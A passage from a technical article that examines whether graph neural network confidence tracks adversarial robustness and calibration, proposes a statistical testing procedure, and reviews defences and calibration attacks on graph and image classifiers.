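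A trained model could learn to reverse the scores if most nodes were like this, but a minority of such nodes in a homophilic graph would remain a problem. If a node's neighbours all belong to one other class, a GCN may confidently assign the node to that class, and an attacker may need many changes to flip the prediction. The prediction would be robust, over-confident and wrong, which counts against claim 2. Comparing the node's predicted class with those of its neighbours would not reveal the problem, because they would all be the same.

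Huang and colleagues measured calibration on two heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, and on citation networks. They used GraphSAGE, FAGCN (designed with heterophilic graphs in mind) and GCNII (a very deep network). The table gives the ECE in percent before and after their correction, SCAR.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 9.9 / 4.9 | 10.1 / 4.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 11.1 / 7.2 |
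| FAGCN | 15.9 / 4.6 | 20.6 / 4.9 | 15.8 / 7.0 | 10.4 / 7.9 |
| GCNII | 35.5 / 9.8 | 35.3 / 8.7 | 18.1 / 7.0 | 17.8 / 8.9 |

The uncorrected errors are not consistently larger on the heterophilic graphs, and GCNII's are about half as large there. SCAR raises confidence, and it reduced the error in every case, so these models were probably under-confident on most nodes in both kinds of graph. These averages could still hide a minority of robust, over-confident nodes. Finding them would require measuring budgets on these graphs and comparing accuracy with confidence among the nodes that are hardest to flip.

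## Running the test, with a worked example

A researcher who tests the link should make every analysis choice before looking at any correlation. Three uncertainty scores, three sets of permitted edge changes and two ways of reporting budgets give 18 possible analyses. If no link existed and the analyses were independent, at least one would have a 60% chance of being significant at the 5% level. Analyses of the same graph share data, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

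The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the claim to test: confidence (claim 1), calibration (claim 2) or agreement between training runs (claim 3). Name one main result for each.
2. Fix which edges an attacker may change and which uncertainty score to use.
3. Split the nodes into four sets: one for training, one for deciding when to stop training, one for fitting a temperature and one for the test.
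4. Train the same design with several seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights.
5. Count a prediction as flipped when it leaves the class the model originally predicted, whether or not that class was correct.
6. Measure every test node's minimum budget, and note whether the result is exact or only a bound.
7. Compute the association within each trained model, both for all test nodes and for nodes of similar degree.
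8. Repeat the analysis on other splits and graphs, and run checks that could prove the result wrong.

### Claim 1 on eight invented nodes

Suppose that a graph has four test nodes with few edges and four with many.

| Node | Degree | Confidence | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | low | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | low | 0.80 | 2 |
| D | low | 0.90 | 2 |
| E | high | 0.50 | 5 |
| F | high | 0.55 | 6 |
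| G | high | 0.65 | 8 |
| H | high | 0.75 | 9 |

Kendall's tau-b is a suitable measure because it uses only the order of the values and allows for ties. SciPy, a software library for scientific computing, defines it as

$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

A pair of nodes agrees if the node with the higher confidence also has the larger budget. $P$ is the number of pairs that agree and $Q$ the number that disagree. $T$ pairs tie only in budget, and $U$ pairs tie only in confidence. The eight nodes form 28 pairs:

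| Pairs | Agree | Disagree | Tie in budget | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low degree | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Both high degree | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of each | 3 | 13 | 0 | – |
| All | 13 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Among all eight nodes, tau-b is zero, so confidence does not predict which nodes are hard to flip. Yet when two nodes have similar degree, the more confident one never has the smaller budget. The high-degree nodes have larger budgets but mostly lower confidence, which hides the association within each group. Counting only the 12 pairs of similar degree gives an adjusted figure of $10/\sqrt{12\times10}=0.91$. Both results are worth reporting, because the overall figure is needed for picking out fragile nodes across a whole graph and the adjusted one for studying how the model works.

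The low-degree nodes get 0.82 instead of 1 only because of ties. Ties matter much more on real graphs. The 330 changes that Zhang and colleagues needed for 250 Cora nodes would fit a graph with 170 budgets of one and 80 budgets of two. In that case 13,600 of the 31,125 pairs differ in budget, and even a perfect separation of the two groups by confidence gives a tau-b of only

$$\sqrt{13{,}600/31{,}125}=0.66$$

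A tau-b of 0.60 would then mean that confidence and budget agree for 95% of the pairs that differ in budget. Without ties, a tau of 0.75, which is typical of the adversarially trained image classifiers that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, means they agree for only 87.5% of pairs. Results from graphs and images are therefore hard to compare by tau-b alone. Reporting $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$ as well helps, because it leaves out the ties.

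### Searches that stop before the prediction flips

An attack usually has a limit on the number of changes it can make. Zhang and colleagues, for example, stopped their greedy attacks after 1,000 edge changes. If the prediction has not flipped by then, the number of changes needed is censored, meaning the researcher knows only that it is above the limit.

Suppose the search on the eight nodes stops after five changes. Node E flips at five, and F, G and H need more. E still ranks below the other three, but their order is unknown, so they share the top rank. Among the high-degree nodes, three pairs now agree and three tie, so tau-b falls from 1 to 0.71. Leaving out F, G and H would be worse, because it would remove the most robust nodes. Recording five for them would also be wrong, because all four high-degree nodes would then tie and tau-b would be undefined.

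If the limit varies between nodes, for instance because it equals their degree, some pairs cannot be ordered. A node that survives its limit of three changes might be more or less robust than a node that flips at five. Overlapping intervals from certificates and attacks cause the same problem. One can leave such pairs out and report their number, or compute the highest and lowest tau-b that the intervals allow.

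### Claim 2 as a regression

The stricter test of claim 2 is whether the budget helps to predict accuracy once confidence is known. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, can test this on the nodes of one trained model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}+\beta_2\log_2\rho$$

where $\hat c$ is the confidence and $\rho$ the minimum budget. A model that is perfectly calibrated at every budget has $\beta_0=0$, $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$. If $\beta_2$ is not zero, nodes with the same confidence but different budgets have different chances of being right, so confidence misses something that robustness reveals.

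A positive $\beta_2$ is not enough to establish claim 2, because it doesn't show where the model is well calibrated. Both invented models below have $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.5$. The table gives the accuracy of their predictions with a confidence of 0.80.

| Budget | Accuracy if $\beta_0=0$ | Accuracy if $\beta_0=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

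The first model is calibrated on the most fragile nodes and increasingly under-confident on the others, which contradicts claim 2. The second model is over-confident by 0.20 on the most fragile nodes and calibrated at a budget of four, as claim 2 predicts, but becomes under-confident at eight. The regression therefore needs to be reported alongside the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) for each range of budgets.

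The formula also assumes a straight-line relation between the two log-odds. If the true relation is curved, $\beta_2$ can differ from zero only because the budget is correlated with confidence. One safeguard is to replace the straight line with a separate constant for each of ten narrow ranges of confidence. The regression can also include degree and the neighbours' agreement.

To see how much the budget improves predictions, one can fit the regression with and without it on half of the test nodes and compare the two versions on the other half. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) mentions two measures that need no bins, the likelihood and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. Suppose a model gives every node a confidence of 0.80 and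 is right on 70% of the fragile half and 90% of the robust half. Its Brier score is 0.16, and using the budget to replace 0.80 with 0.70 and 0.90 lowers it to 0.15. The model's overall ECE was zero before this correction, so the ECE alone would not have shown any room for improvement.

### Why small groups look badly calibrated

In the same example, the ECE is 0.10 in both the fragile half and the robust half. Only the signed gap distinguishes them, at +0.10 in one and −0.10 in the other.

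The ECE also tends to overestimate calibration error in small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 25 nodes, it gets 20 predictions right on average, but 18 or 22 would not be unusual, and either gives an error of 0.08. Because the ECE uses absolute values, these chance errors don't cancel, and the expected ECE is 0.06 instead of zero. Dividing the 25 nodes into five bins of five raises the expected ECE to 0.13.

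This bias is larger where accuracy is closer to one half. For 25 nodes in a single bin, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is 0.08 if confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, and 0.03 if both are 0.96. Robust groups usually have higher accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model would tend to show a lower ECE for them and seem to confirm claim 2. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) sets aside a different error, the ECE's tendency to underestimate miscalibration, because the study compares ECEs with each other. Such a comparison is safe only if the error is about equal in both groups, and the bias described here would differ between fragile and robust nodes.

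Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. Ten equal groups of Cora's 1,988 test nodes would have about 199 nodes each, so comparing their ECEs could reveal only large differences.

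Choosing the bins differently reduces the problem. Bins with equal numbers of nodes gave less bias than bins of equal width in all of the realistic simulations that Roelofs and colleagues ran. Using fewer bins also helps when data are scarce. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias that imply an optimal number of bins, and Roelofs and colleagues found that this number grows with the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues' method chooses the number by starting with two bins and adding more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

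A simulation can also estimate the bias for a given set of nodes. It marks each node's prediction as correct with a probability equal to the node's confidence, then computes the ECE of each robustness group. The average ECE over a thousand runs is what perfect calibration would produce, and only an ECE clearly above it is evidence of miscalibration. The signed gap needs no correction, because its chance errors are positive as often as negative. But over-confidence and under-confidence within a group can cancel in the signed gap, so both measures are needed.

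### Claim 3 with repeated training

For claim 3, the simplest measure for node $v$ is the variance of a predicted probability over $M$ training runs:

$$s_v^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{m,v}-\bar p_v)^2$$

The probability must refer to the same class in every run. If one run gives class A a probability of 0.9 and another gives class B 0.9, the variance of these confidences is zero even though the runs predict different classes. In a two-class problem, the probabilities of class A would be 0.9 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.32.

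Qin and colleagues used five runs, which was enough because they averaged the variance over all the images in a bin. A correlation across single nodes needs more runs. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 70% of the true variance with five runs and about 20% with fifty.

The run that supplies the budgets should not contribute to the variance. Otherwise, one unusual run that places a node close to the decision boundary can lower the node's budget and raise its variance, which would create a negative correlation by itself. With ten runs, each can supply the budgets in turn while the other nine supply the variance. If claim 3 is true, tau-b between budget and variance should then be negative.

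Claim 3 can also follow from claim 1. If a node's predicted probability has a mean of 0.98 over many runs, its variance is at most 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. With a mean of 0.60, the variance can reach 0.24. Predictions for confident nodes therefore can't vary much between runs. Comparing nodes with the same mean probability shows whether robust nodes are more stable than their confidence implies.

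Disagreement between predicted labels avoids this limit but produces many ties. On most of the graphs that Klabunde and Lemmerich tested, two copies of a model disagreed on only 3–4% of nodes. The disagreement rate was almost always at least ten times as high for nodes that one copy misclassified as for nodes that it classified correctly.

### Nodes that share neighbours

Standard errors and p-values usually assume independent observations, but nodes in a graph are not independent. A two-layer GCN's output for a node depends on everything within two steps of that node, so the outputs for two nodes up to four steps apart can share inputs.

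One consequence is that ordinary intervals are too narrow. If $n$ nodes fall into groups of $s$, and values within a group have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(s-1)r\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single value. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is 2.2, and the standard error is 48% larger than the usual formula implies. A difference in accuracy with a nominal standard error of 2 points would really have one of 3. To allow for this, a researcher can divide the graph into communities with few edges between them and compute intervals by resampling whole communities instead of single nodes. The result is still approximate, because some edges cross between communities.

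The dependence can also make unrelated quantities appear associated. Lee and Ogburn (2019) explain this in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* with two unrelated series of numbers, each of which rises or falls according to its own coin toss. Every pair of series then has a strong positive or negative correlation, although the average over many pairs is zero. Budget and confidence could behave similarly if both vary smoothly across a graph, because neighbouring nodes then provide much the same evidence.

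These spurious associations point in random directions across independent graphs, so they average out. Running more seeds doesn't help, because every run uses the same graph. A confound such as degree can push the result in the same direction on every graph, so repetition can't remove it, and it is still necessary to compare nodes with similar degree.

If only one graph is available, a researcher can try to remove the dependence between nodes before computing the association. *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables* (Dong, Zigler and Lee, 2025) adapts pre-whitening from time series analysis. Pre-whitening estimates a matrix $V$ of the covariances between nodes and multiplies both variables by $V^{-1/2}$, which makes each variable's values uncorrelated across nodes if $V$ is right.

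The difficulty is choosing $V$. In a ten-node example, Dong and colleagues repeatedly mixed each node's value with its neighbours' values. After one round, nodes two steps apart were correlated, and after two rounds almost all connected pairs were. A two-layer GCN also mixes twice, so this pattern could be a starting point for $V$, but the GCN's nonlinear steps and the similarity of neighbours' original features complicate it. In their simulations, pre-whitening reduced spurious associations when its assumptions held but was sensitive to violations. It also suits continuous quantities better than budgets of one or two edges. For these reasons, it works better as a secondary analysis than as a substitute for more graphs.

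### How often to repeat

Hsu and colleagues provide a useful model for how to repeat the test. They split the nodes into labelled and unlabelled sets five times, used three-fold cross-validation on the labelled set and trained from five random starting points, for a total of 75 runs per experiment. In a test of robustness, the amount of computation depends mainly on the budgets, which the researcher has to measure again for every trained model.

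The 75 runs are not 75 independent results, because they reuse the same nodes and edges. Dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{75}$ would give a very small standard error that describes only the training procedure on one graph. It is better to average the runs on each graph and then compare the averages between graphs. If there were no link and seven graphs were independent, all seven averages would be positive by chance only once in 128 times. Real collections contain several similar graphs, such as citation networks or product networks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent graphs would.

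As a supplement, a researcher can easily generate dozens of independent synthetic graphs with chosen edge probabilities and run the whole procedure on each. The researcher can also use these graphs to check the analysis itself. For the ideal classifier that Gosch and colleagues calculated, confidence determines the budget and every probability is correct, so the analysis should find a positive tau-b for claim 1 and a $\beta_2$ near zero for claim 2. If it doesn't, the analysis contains an error.

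### Checks that can fail

Shuffling the budgets among nodes of similar degree should destroy the association. In the eight-node example, the low-degree nodes' budgets (1, 1, 2 and 2) can be arranged in six ways and the high-degree nodes' four different budgets in 24, which gives 144 combinations. Only one of these has no disagreeing pair within either group, so the observed result would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.007. On a real graph this probability would be too small, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbours. The check is more useful for finding mistakes, because a pattern that survives the shuffle has another cause, such as degree or the definition of a flip.

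Repeating the test with a second attack shows how much the result depends on the choice of attack. In a related check on images, Ngnawé and colleagues calculated the share that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255, and compared it with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. But two attacks can give similar totals and still rank individual inputs differently, so a test on graphs should compare the budgets node by node. On Cora, MiBTack needed 330 changes across 250 nodes, and its closest competitor needed 357. If each of the 27 extra changes fell on a different node, more than a tenth of the nodes would have a different budget. The association should be recomputed with the second set of budgets, and again with the smaller of the two budgets for each node.

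Changing the temperature tests the code as well as the conclusions. Tau-b between budget and logit margin must stay the same. With two classes, $\beta_2$ and tau-b for confidence must too, because a new temperature multiplies the log-odds of every confidence by the same number, which $\beta_1$ absorbs. If any of these changes by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake. If a conclusion reverses under a reasonable temperature, it reflects the scale of the scores.

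Finally, the researcher should repeat the tests of claims 1 and 3 on correctly classified nodes alone, in case a few misclassified nodes with small budgets produce most of the association. This check doesn't work for claim 2, because accuracy on correctly classified nodes is always 1.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Tau-b for claim 1 is positive overall and among nodes of similar degree, on most graphs | Claim 1, with degree ruled out as the only cause |
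| Tau-b is positive overall but near zero among nodes of similar degree | Confidence helps to find robust nodes, but only through its relation to degree |
| Tau-b is near zero overall but positive among nodes of similar degree | Claim 1 at a given degree; confidence is a poor guide across the whole graph |
| Tau-b is positive for all nodes but near zero for correct predictions | The association comes mainly from errors |
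| Robust groups have a lower ECE, but $\beta_2$ is near zero | The groups differ in confidence or sampling bias; robustness adds no information about accuracy |
| $\beta_2$ is positive, and the signed gap shrinks from positive towards zero as budgets rise | Claim 2 |
| $\beta_2$ is positive, and the signed gap goes from zero to negative | Robustness adds information, but claim 2 is false because robust nodes are under-confident |
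| Robust nodes vary less between runs, even at equal mean probability | Claim 3, beyond what confidence implies |
| Robust nodes vary less only because their probabilities are close to 1 | Claim 3, as a consequence of claim 1 |
| The sign of the association changes from graph to graph | No general link; shared neighbours may explain the individual results |

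## Using one quantity to estimate the other, and what an attacker can do

If confidence rises with the minimum budget, each can be used to estimate the other. The main benefit is saving computation, because one run of a model gives the confidence of every node, whereas measuring the budgets takes many runs per node. Someone protecting a network could therefore run attacks or certificates only on the nodes with the smallest logit margins, much as the logit margin helps to detect fragile images. Knowing which inputs are fragile can also improve confidence, as adaptive label smoothing does for image classifiers.

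Both uses assume that the confidence comes from the original graph. An attacker who has already changed some edges may have changed the confidence as well.

### Giving uncertain nodes less weight

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence called UAG that treats high uncertainty as a sign that a node may be under attack. It gives each node $u$ a weight that falls with its uncertainty $U_u$, and gives each edge the smaller weight of its two ends:

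$$A(u)=e^{-\zeta U_u},\qquad w_{uv}=\min\big(A(u),A(v)\big)$$

The positive number $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\zeta=1$, a node with an uncertainty of 0.1 has a weight of 0.90, and a node with an uncertainty of 1 has a weight of 0.37. The edge between them has a weight of 0.37.

UAG uses two kinds of uncertainty and applies whichever gives the lower weight. One is the variance of the predictions under Monte Carlo dropout, which here also removes random nodes and edges. The other is the number of classes among the labelled nodes within two steps of a node. A second GCN learns to predict this number. Feng and colleagues chose it because many attacks connect nodes of different classes. They found accuracy usually fell as the number rose, both on clean graphs and on graphs where an attack had changed 20% of the edges.

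The rule for edge weights limits how much an uncertain node can affect others, but it gives the uncertain node itself less protection. Suppose a fragile target has a weight of 0.4, and its neighbours and a newly connected hostile node all have weights of 0.9. The target's edges and its own features then all have a weight of 0.4. In a single layer this only rescales the target's scores, so the hostile edge keeps its relative influence. The defence reduces that influence only if the hostile node is more uncertain than the target. An attacker can avoid this reduction by choosing hostile nodes that the model classifies with little uncertainty.

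The class count also tends to rise with degree. If each labelled node nearby has a 20% chance of belonging to another class, a node with two labelled nodes nearby has a 36% chance that at least one belongs to another class. With ten, the chance is 89%. Well-connected nodes would therefore often receive a higher uncertainty, even though they tend to have larger budgets. The count may still help to predict errors, but it is a poor indicator of a small budget unless the nodes being compared have similar degrees.

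Feng and colleagues tested UAG on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed against three attacks. The first added random edges. The second, DICE, deleted edges within classes and added edges between them. The third, Mettack, chose changes by their estimated effect on the model's loss. Feng and colleagues reported that UAG outperformed RGCN by a significant margin. RGCN is an earlier defence that represents each node by a probability distribution.

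DICE is a favourable test for UAG because it directly increases the number of classes near a node. None of the three attacks is designed to keep the uncertainty of hostile nodes low. The JacGCN defence also looked strong until Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to it. UAG's gains are therefore evidence of protection only against attacks that were not adapted to it.

### Adversarial changes as a probe of uncertainty

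Another approach keeps the model fixed, changes the input and records how far the output moves. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, defined the uncertainty span of an input as

$$S(x)=\max_{\delta}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\delta}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all changes up to a chosen size. A large span means that an attacker can make the same input look either clear-cut or doubtful.

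For an image classifier with two classes, the upper end of this range is closely tied to the input margin, because a gradual change can flip the prediction only by passing through the decision boundary, where the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. On a graph, an edge change can jump over the boundary. If changing one edge moves the score gap from 1 to −1, the predicted class changes but the entropy is 0.58 both before and after. A probe for graphs should therefore track the probability of the originally predicted class, which falls from 0.73 to 0.27 in this example.

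Such a probe can rank nodes with equal confidence by their robustness. In the earlier averaging example, two nodes both had a confidence of 0.77, but one took 2 added edges to flip and the other took 19. A single hostile edge lowers the confidence of the first to 0.60 and that of the second to 0.75, so the less robust node has the larger drop.

However, this sensitivity is itself a measure of robustness, so it would correlate with the minimum budget partly by definition, as do certificates that are calculated using the confidence. It would be fairer to test whether the probe predicts errors better than confidence does. Kalita and Singh's results on images are discouraging, but they cover only mild, non-adversarial changes.

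### Attacks that change only the confidence

In a calibration attack, the attacker changes the input so that the model's confidence becomes misleading but the predicted class stays the same. Accuracy doesn't change, so someone who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested four versions on image classifiers. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 network that classified 88% of CIFAR-100 images correctly.

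| Attack | Effect it aims for | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | Lower every confidence | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | Raise every confidence | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Random confidence | Move each confidence to a random value | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower it for correct predictions, raise it for errors | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Raising confidence did much less damage than lowering it because the model was already accurate. If every confidence is 1, the ECE is one minus the accuracy, or 0.12 here. Raising confidence can improve calibration if the model was under-confident. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, the ECE of a vision transformer fell from 0.14 to 0.08 under the overconfidence attack. GNNs are usually under-confident, so the same could happen on graphs.

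Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with a confidence of about 0.90, the attack needed 9 queries on average to lower the confidence by 0.10, and 37 to raise it by the same amount. Standard attack detectors did worse on calibration attacks than on ordinary ones. For example, the AUROC of one detector on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the attack lowered confidence without changing the class.

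Temperature scaling gave no protection against the maximum miscalibration attack. It reduced the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images to 0.03, but the attack then raised it to 0.64. The temperature corrects an average error on clean data, while the attack introduces errors that differ from image to image.

### Calibration attacks on graphs

*The Confidence Trap* extends this work to GCNs. The attacker knows the model's gradients and confidences and may change only the target node's edges. The attacker tries either to lower or to raise the model's confidence in the target's predicted class without changing that class. In a fraud detection system, for example, a fraudster might connect to trusted accounts so that the model labels their account as legitimate with high confidence.

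On 100 target nodes, the proposed attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average, while random changes to the target's edges lowered it by 0.24. The confidence of these nodes was therefore unstable even without a skilled attacker, which matters for graphs with many missing or spurious edges.

A simpler attack, adapted from the image version, failed on 24 of the 100 nodes. In a separate analysis, its failures clustered among predictions with confidence around 0.55, where a single edge change could flip the class. This fits the idea that low-confidence nodes are often fragile, but the analysis did not measure their minimum budgets.

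The next table gives the ECE before and after the overconfidence attack for five calibration methods. Vector and matrix scaling both extend temperature scaling. Vector scaling adjusts each class score separately, while matrix scaling adjusts them in combination. DCGC uses the graph, as CaGCN does, and changes the edge weights.

| Method | Cora | CoraML | PubMed | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 → 0.070 | 0.016 → 0.033 | 0.055 → 0.062 | 0.047 → 0.041 |
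| Vector scaling | 0.029 → 0.057 | 0.016 → 0.031 | 0.042 → 0.075 | 0.040 → 0.064 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.052 → 0.066 | 0.023 → 0.040 | 0.010 → 0.042 | 0.032 → 0.031 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 → 0.053 | 0.019 → 0.033 | 0.130 → 0.088 | 0.034 → 0.061 |
| DCGC | 0.047 → 0.041 | 0.018 → 0.018 | 0.055 → 0.045 | 0.054 → 0.039 |

*The Confidence Trap* describes the attack as consistently effective, but the ECE rose in only 13 of the 20 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The average ECE rose from about 0.04 to 0.05. Some of the models were probably still under-confident after calibration, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy.

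The underconfidence attack did more damage, producing an average ECE of 0.09 across the same methods and graphs. DCGC resisted it best, with an ECE of 0.03 on Cora, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling and 0.11 for CaGCN. DCGC and CaGCN both use the graph, so using the graph is not enough to make a calibrator robust.

These errors look small next to an average fall in confidence of 0.36. If confidence fell that much on every test node, the ordinary ECE of a well-calibrated model would rise to roughly 0.36. The errors may be small because the experiments used class-wise ECE, which compares the probability of each class with its frequency and averages over the classes. The paper's proofs use this version, which usually gives smaller values. The graph and image figures may therefore not be comparable.

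### Accuracy and the number of classes

*The Confidence Trap* also presents a theorem according to which models with higher accuracy, or with more classes, are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, it gives the ECE after a perfect attack as

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{under}}=q-\frac1K,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{over}}=\frac{(K-2)\,q+1}{K}$$

The first formula is correct for the ordinary ECE. The lowest possible confidence is $1/K$, and if every node has it, the ECE is the accuracy minus $1/K$. With an accuracy of 0.80, this is 0.47 for three classes and 0.66 for seven. The ECE is larger for a more accurate model because its confidence should have been higher.

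The second formula cannot be right. Consider a model with seven classes that classifies every node correctly. If an attacker raises every confidence to 1, confidence equals accuracy and the ECE is zero, but the formula gives 0.86. The error is in how the proof handles the classes that the model did not predict. For each such class, it should count the nodes that truly belong to the class, but it counts correct predictions of other classes instead. With the right count, the class-wise ECE is

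$$\frac{2(1-q)}{K}$$

and the ordinary ECE is $1-q$. Both fall as accuracy rises, and neither increases with the number of classes. More accurate models are therefore less vulnerable to overconfidence attacks, as Obadinma and colleagues observed for images.

Even the first formula gives only the damage from a perfect attack, not how close a real attacker can get by changing a few edges. In the experiments, the average ECE under the underconfidence attack was 0.13 on PubMed (three classes), 0.09 on CiteSeer (six) and 0.08 on Cora (seven). ECE therefore fell as the number of classes rose, the opposite of the predicted order. However, the graphs also differ in other ways, and class-wise averaging would lower the values for graphs with more classes.

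An attacker who knows the true labels can do more damage by both lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues showed that the ECE can then reach $1-q/K$, which is 0.89 for an accuracy of $q=0.80$ and $K=7$ classes. Correct predictions contribute $q(1-1/K)$ to this total, and errors contribute $1-q$.

### Guarantees for calibration

An attack can greatly lower a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class, so a certificate for the class does not limit how far the confidence can fall. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, looked for limits on how badly calibrated a classifier can become under attack. They started from smoothed image classifiers, for which earlier work had given a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence of each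 prediction under attack.

For the Brier score, the worst case is simple. Each correct prediction gets its lowest possible confidence and each error gets its highest:

$$\frac1N\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big)$$

A correct prediction with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 adds at most 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one between 0.4 and 0.8 adds at most 0.64.

The ECE is harder to bound because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose one correct and one wrong prediction share a bin, and both confidences can vary from 0.45 to 0.55. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has confidence 0.45 and the wrong one has 0.55. Their mean confidence is then 0.50, the same as their accuracy, so the ECE is zero. If both confidences are 0.55, the ECE is 0.05. An attacker could also move predictions into different bins. Emde and colleagues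 searched over confidences and bins together, but the search may miss the true maximum, so its result is approximate rather than a guaranteed bound.

Adversarially trained, smoothed CIFAR-10 models had an approximate worst-case ECE of 11% at a radius of 0.05 and 56% at a radius of 1. Further training on examples that harm calibration reduced the ECE at radius 1 to 47%. On ImageNet, this training had only marginal effects.

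The Brier bound could apply to graphs if a verifier supplied confidence limits for each node. RobLight computes upper and lower limits on class scores, which could be a starting point. But an attacker who alters one shared graph cannot always produce the worst case for every node at once, because an edge that harms one node may help another, so the bound would still hold but could be very loose.

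### Whether robust models have safer uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues argued that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates. Suppose that an input belongs to class A with a true probability of $z$. In their simplified model with two classes and unlimited data, ordinary training leads to a predicted probability of $z$. Adversarial training leads to

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

where $\beta$ is how far an attacker can move the probability. For $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the prediction is 0.82 instead of 0.90, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The model becomes under-confident on clean inputs because it allows for an attack that may not occur.

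Ledda and colleagues reasoned that it is harder for an attacker to raise or lower the entropy of an adversarially trained model. To raise entropy to its maximum, the attacker must reach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes more difficult. The attacker must also start from a higher entropy when trying to lower it to a given value. The researchers tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench and concluded that such models give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under common attacks.

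The argument about low entropy is weaker, because a higher starting value also leaves more room to fall. Emde and colleagues' results show both the benefit and the drawback. The table gives the calibration error in percent, using bins with equal numbers of images. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Model | No attack | Most harmful attack | Attack that raises confidence |
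|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.1 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.7 | 25.6 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.7 | 47.2 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.0 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Adversarial training made the calibration error more stable under the most harmful attack on both datasets. Under that attack, the robust model's calibration error was much lower than the ordinary model's on ImageNet, but higher on CIFAR-10, because the robust model was already badly calibrated before the attack. Raising the robust models' confidence reduced their calibration error, as expected if they were under-confident.

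Obadinma and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of three RobustBench models from between 0.14 and 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.25, far below the 0.61 reached by the ordinary ResNet-50. But the robust models classified only 62% to 69% of the images correctly. These comparisons are all between image models, so they don't show whether the most robust nodes within a GNN have the most stable confidence.

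The averaging example gives a reason to expect that they might. Ten hostile edges lower confidence at the node with 30 scores by as much as one does at the node with three. A large neighbourhood makes both the class and the confidence harder to change. To test this on a real graph, a researcher could take nodes of equal initial confidence, measure how much one edge change can move each node's confidence, and compare that with the node's minimum budget.

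### Confidence read from an altered graph

A correlation between confidence and budget on a clean graph doesn't show how either behaves after an attack. Suppose a node and its two neighbours have an average score of 0.4, and each edge an attacker adds contributes −2. The node's confidence is 0.60, and one added edge flips its prediction.

| Graph | Prediction | Confidence | Edges needed to flip it |
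|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 0.60 | 1 |
| After one hostile edge | Wrong | 0.55 | 1 |
| After four hostile edges | Wrong | 0.73 | 4 |

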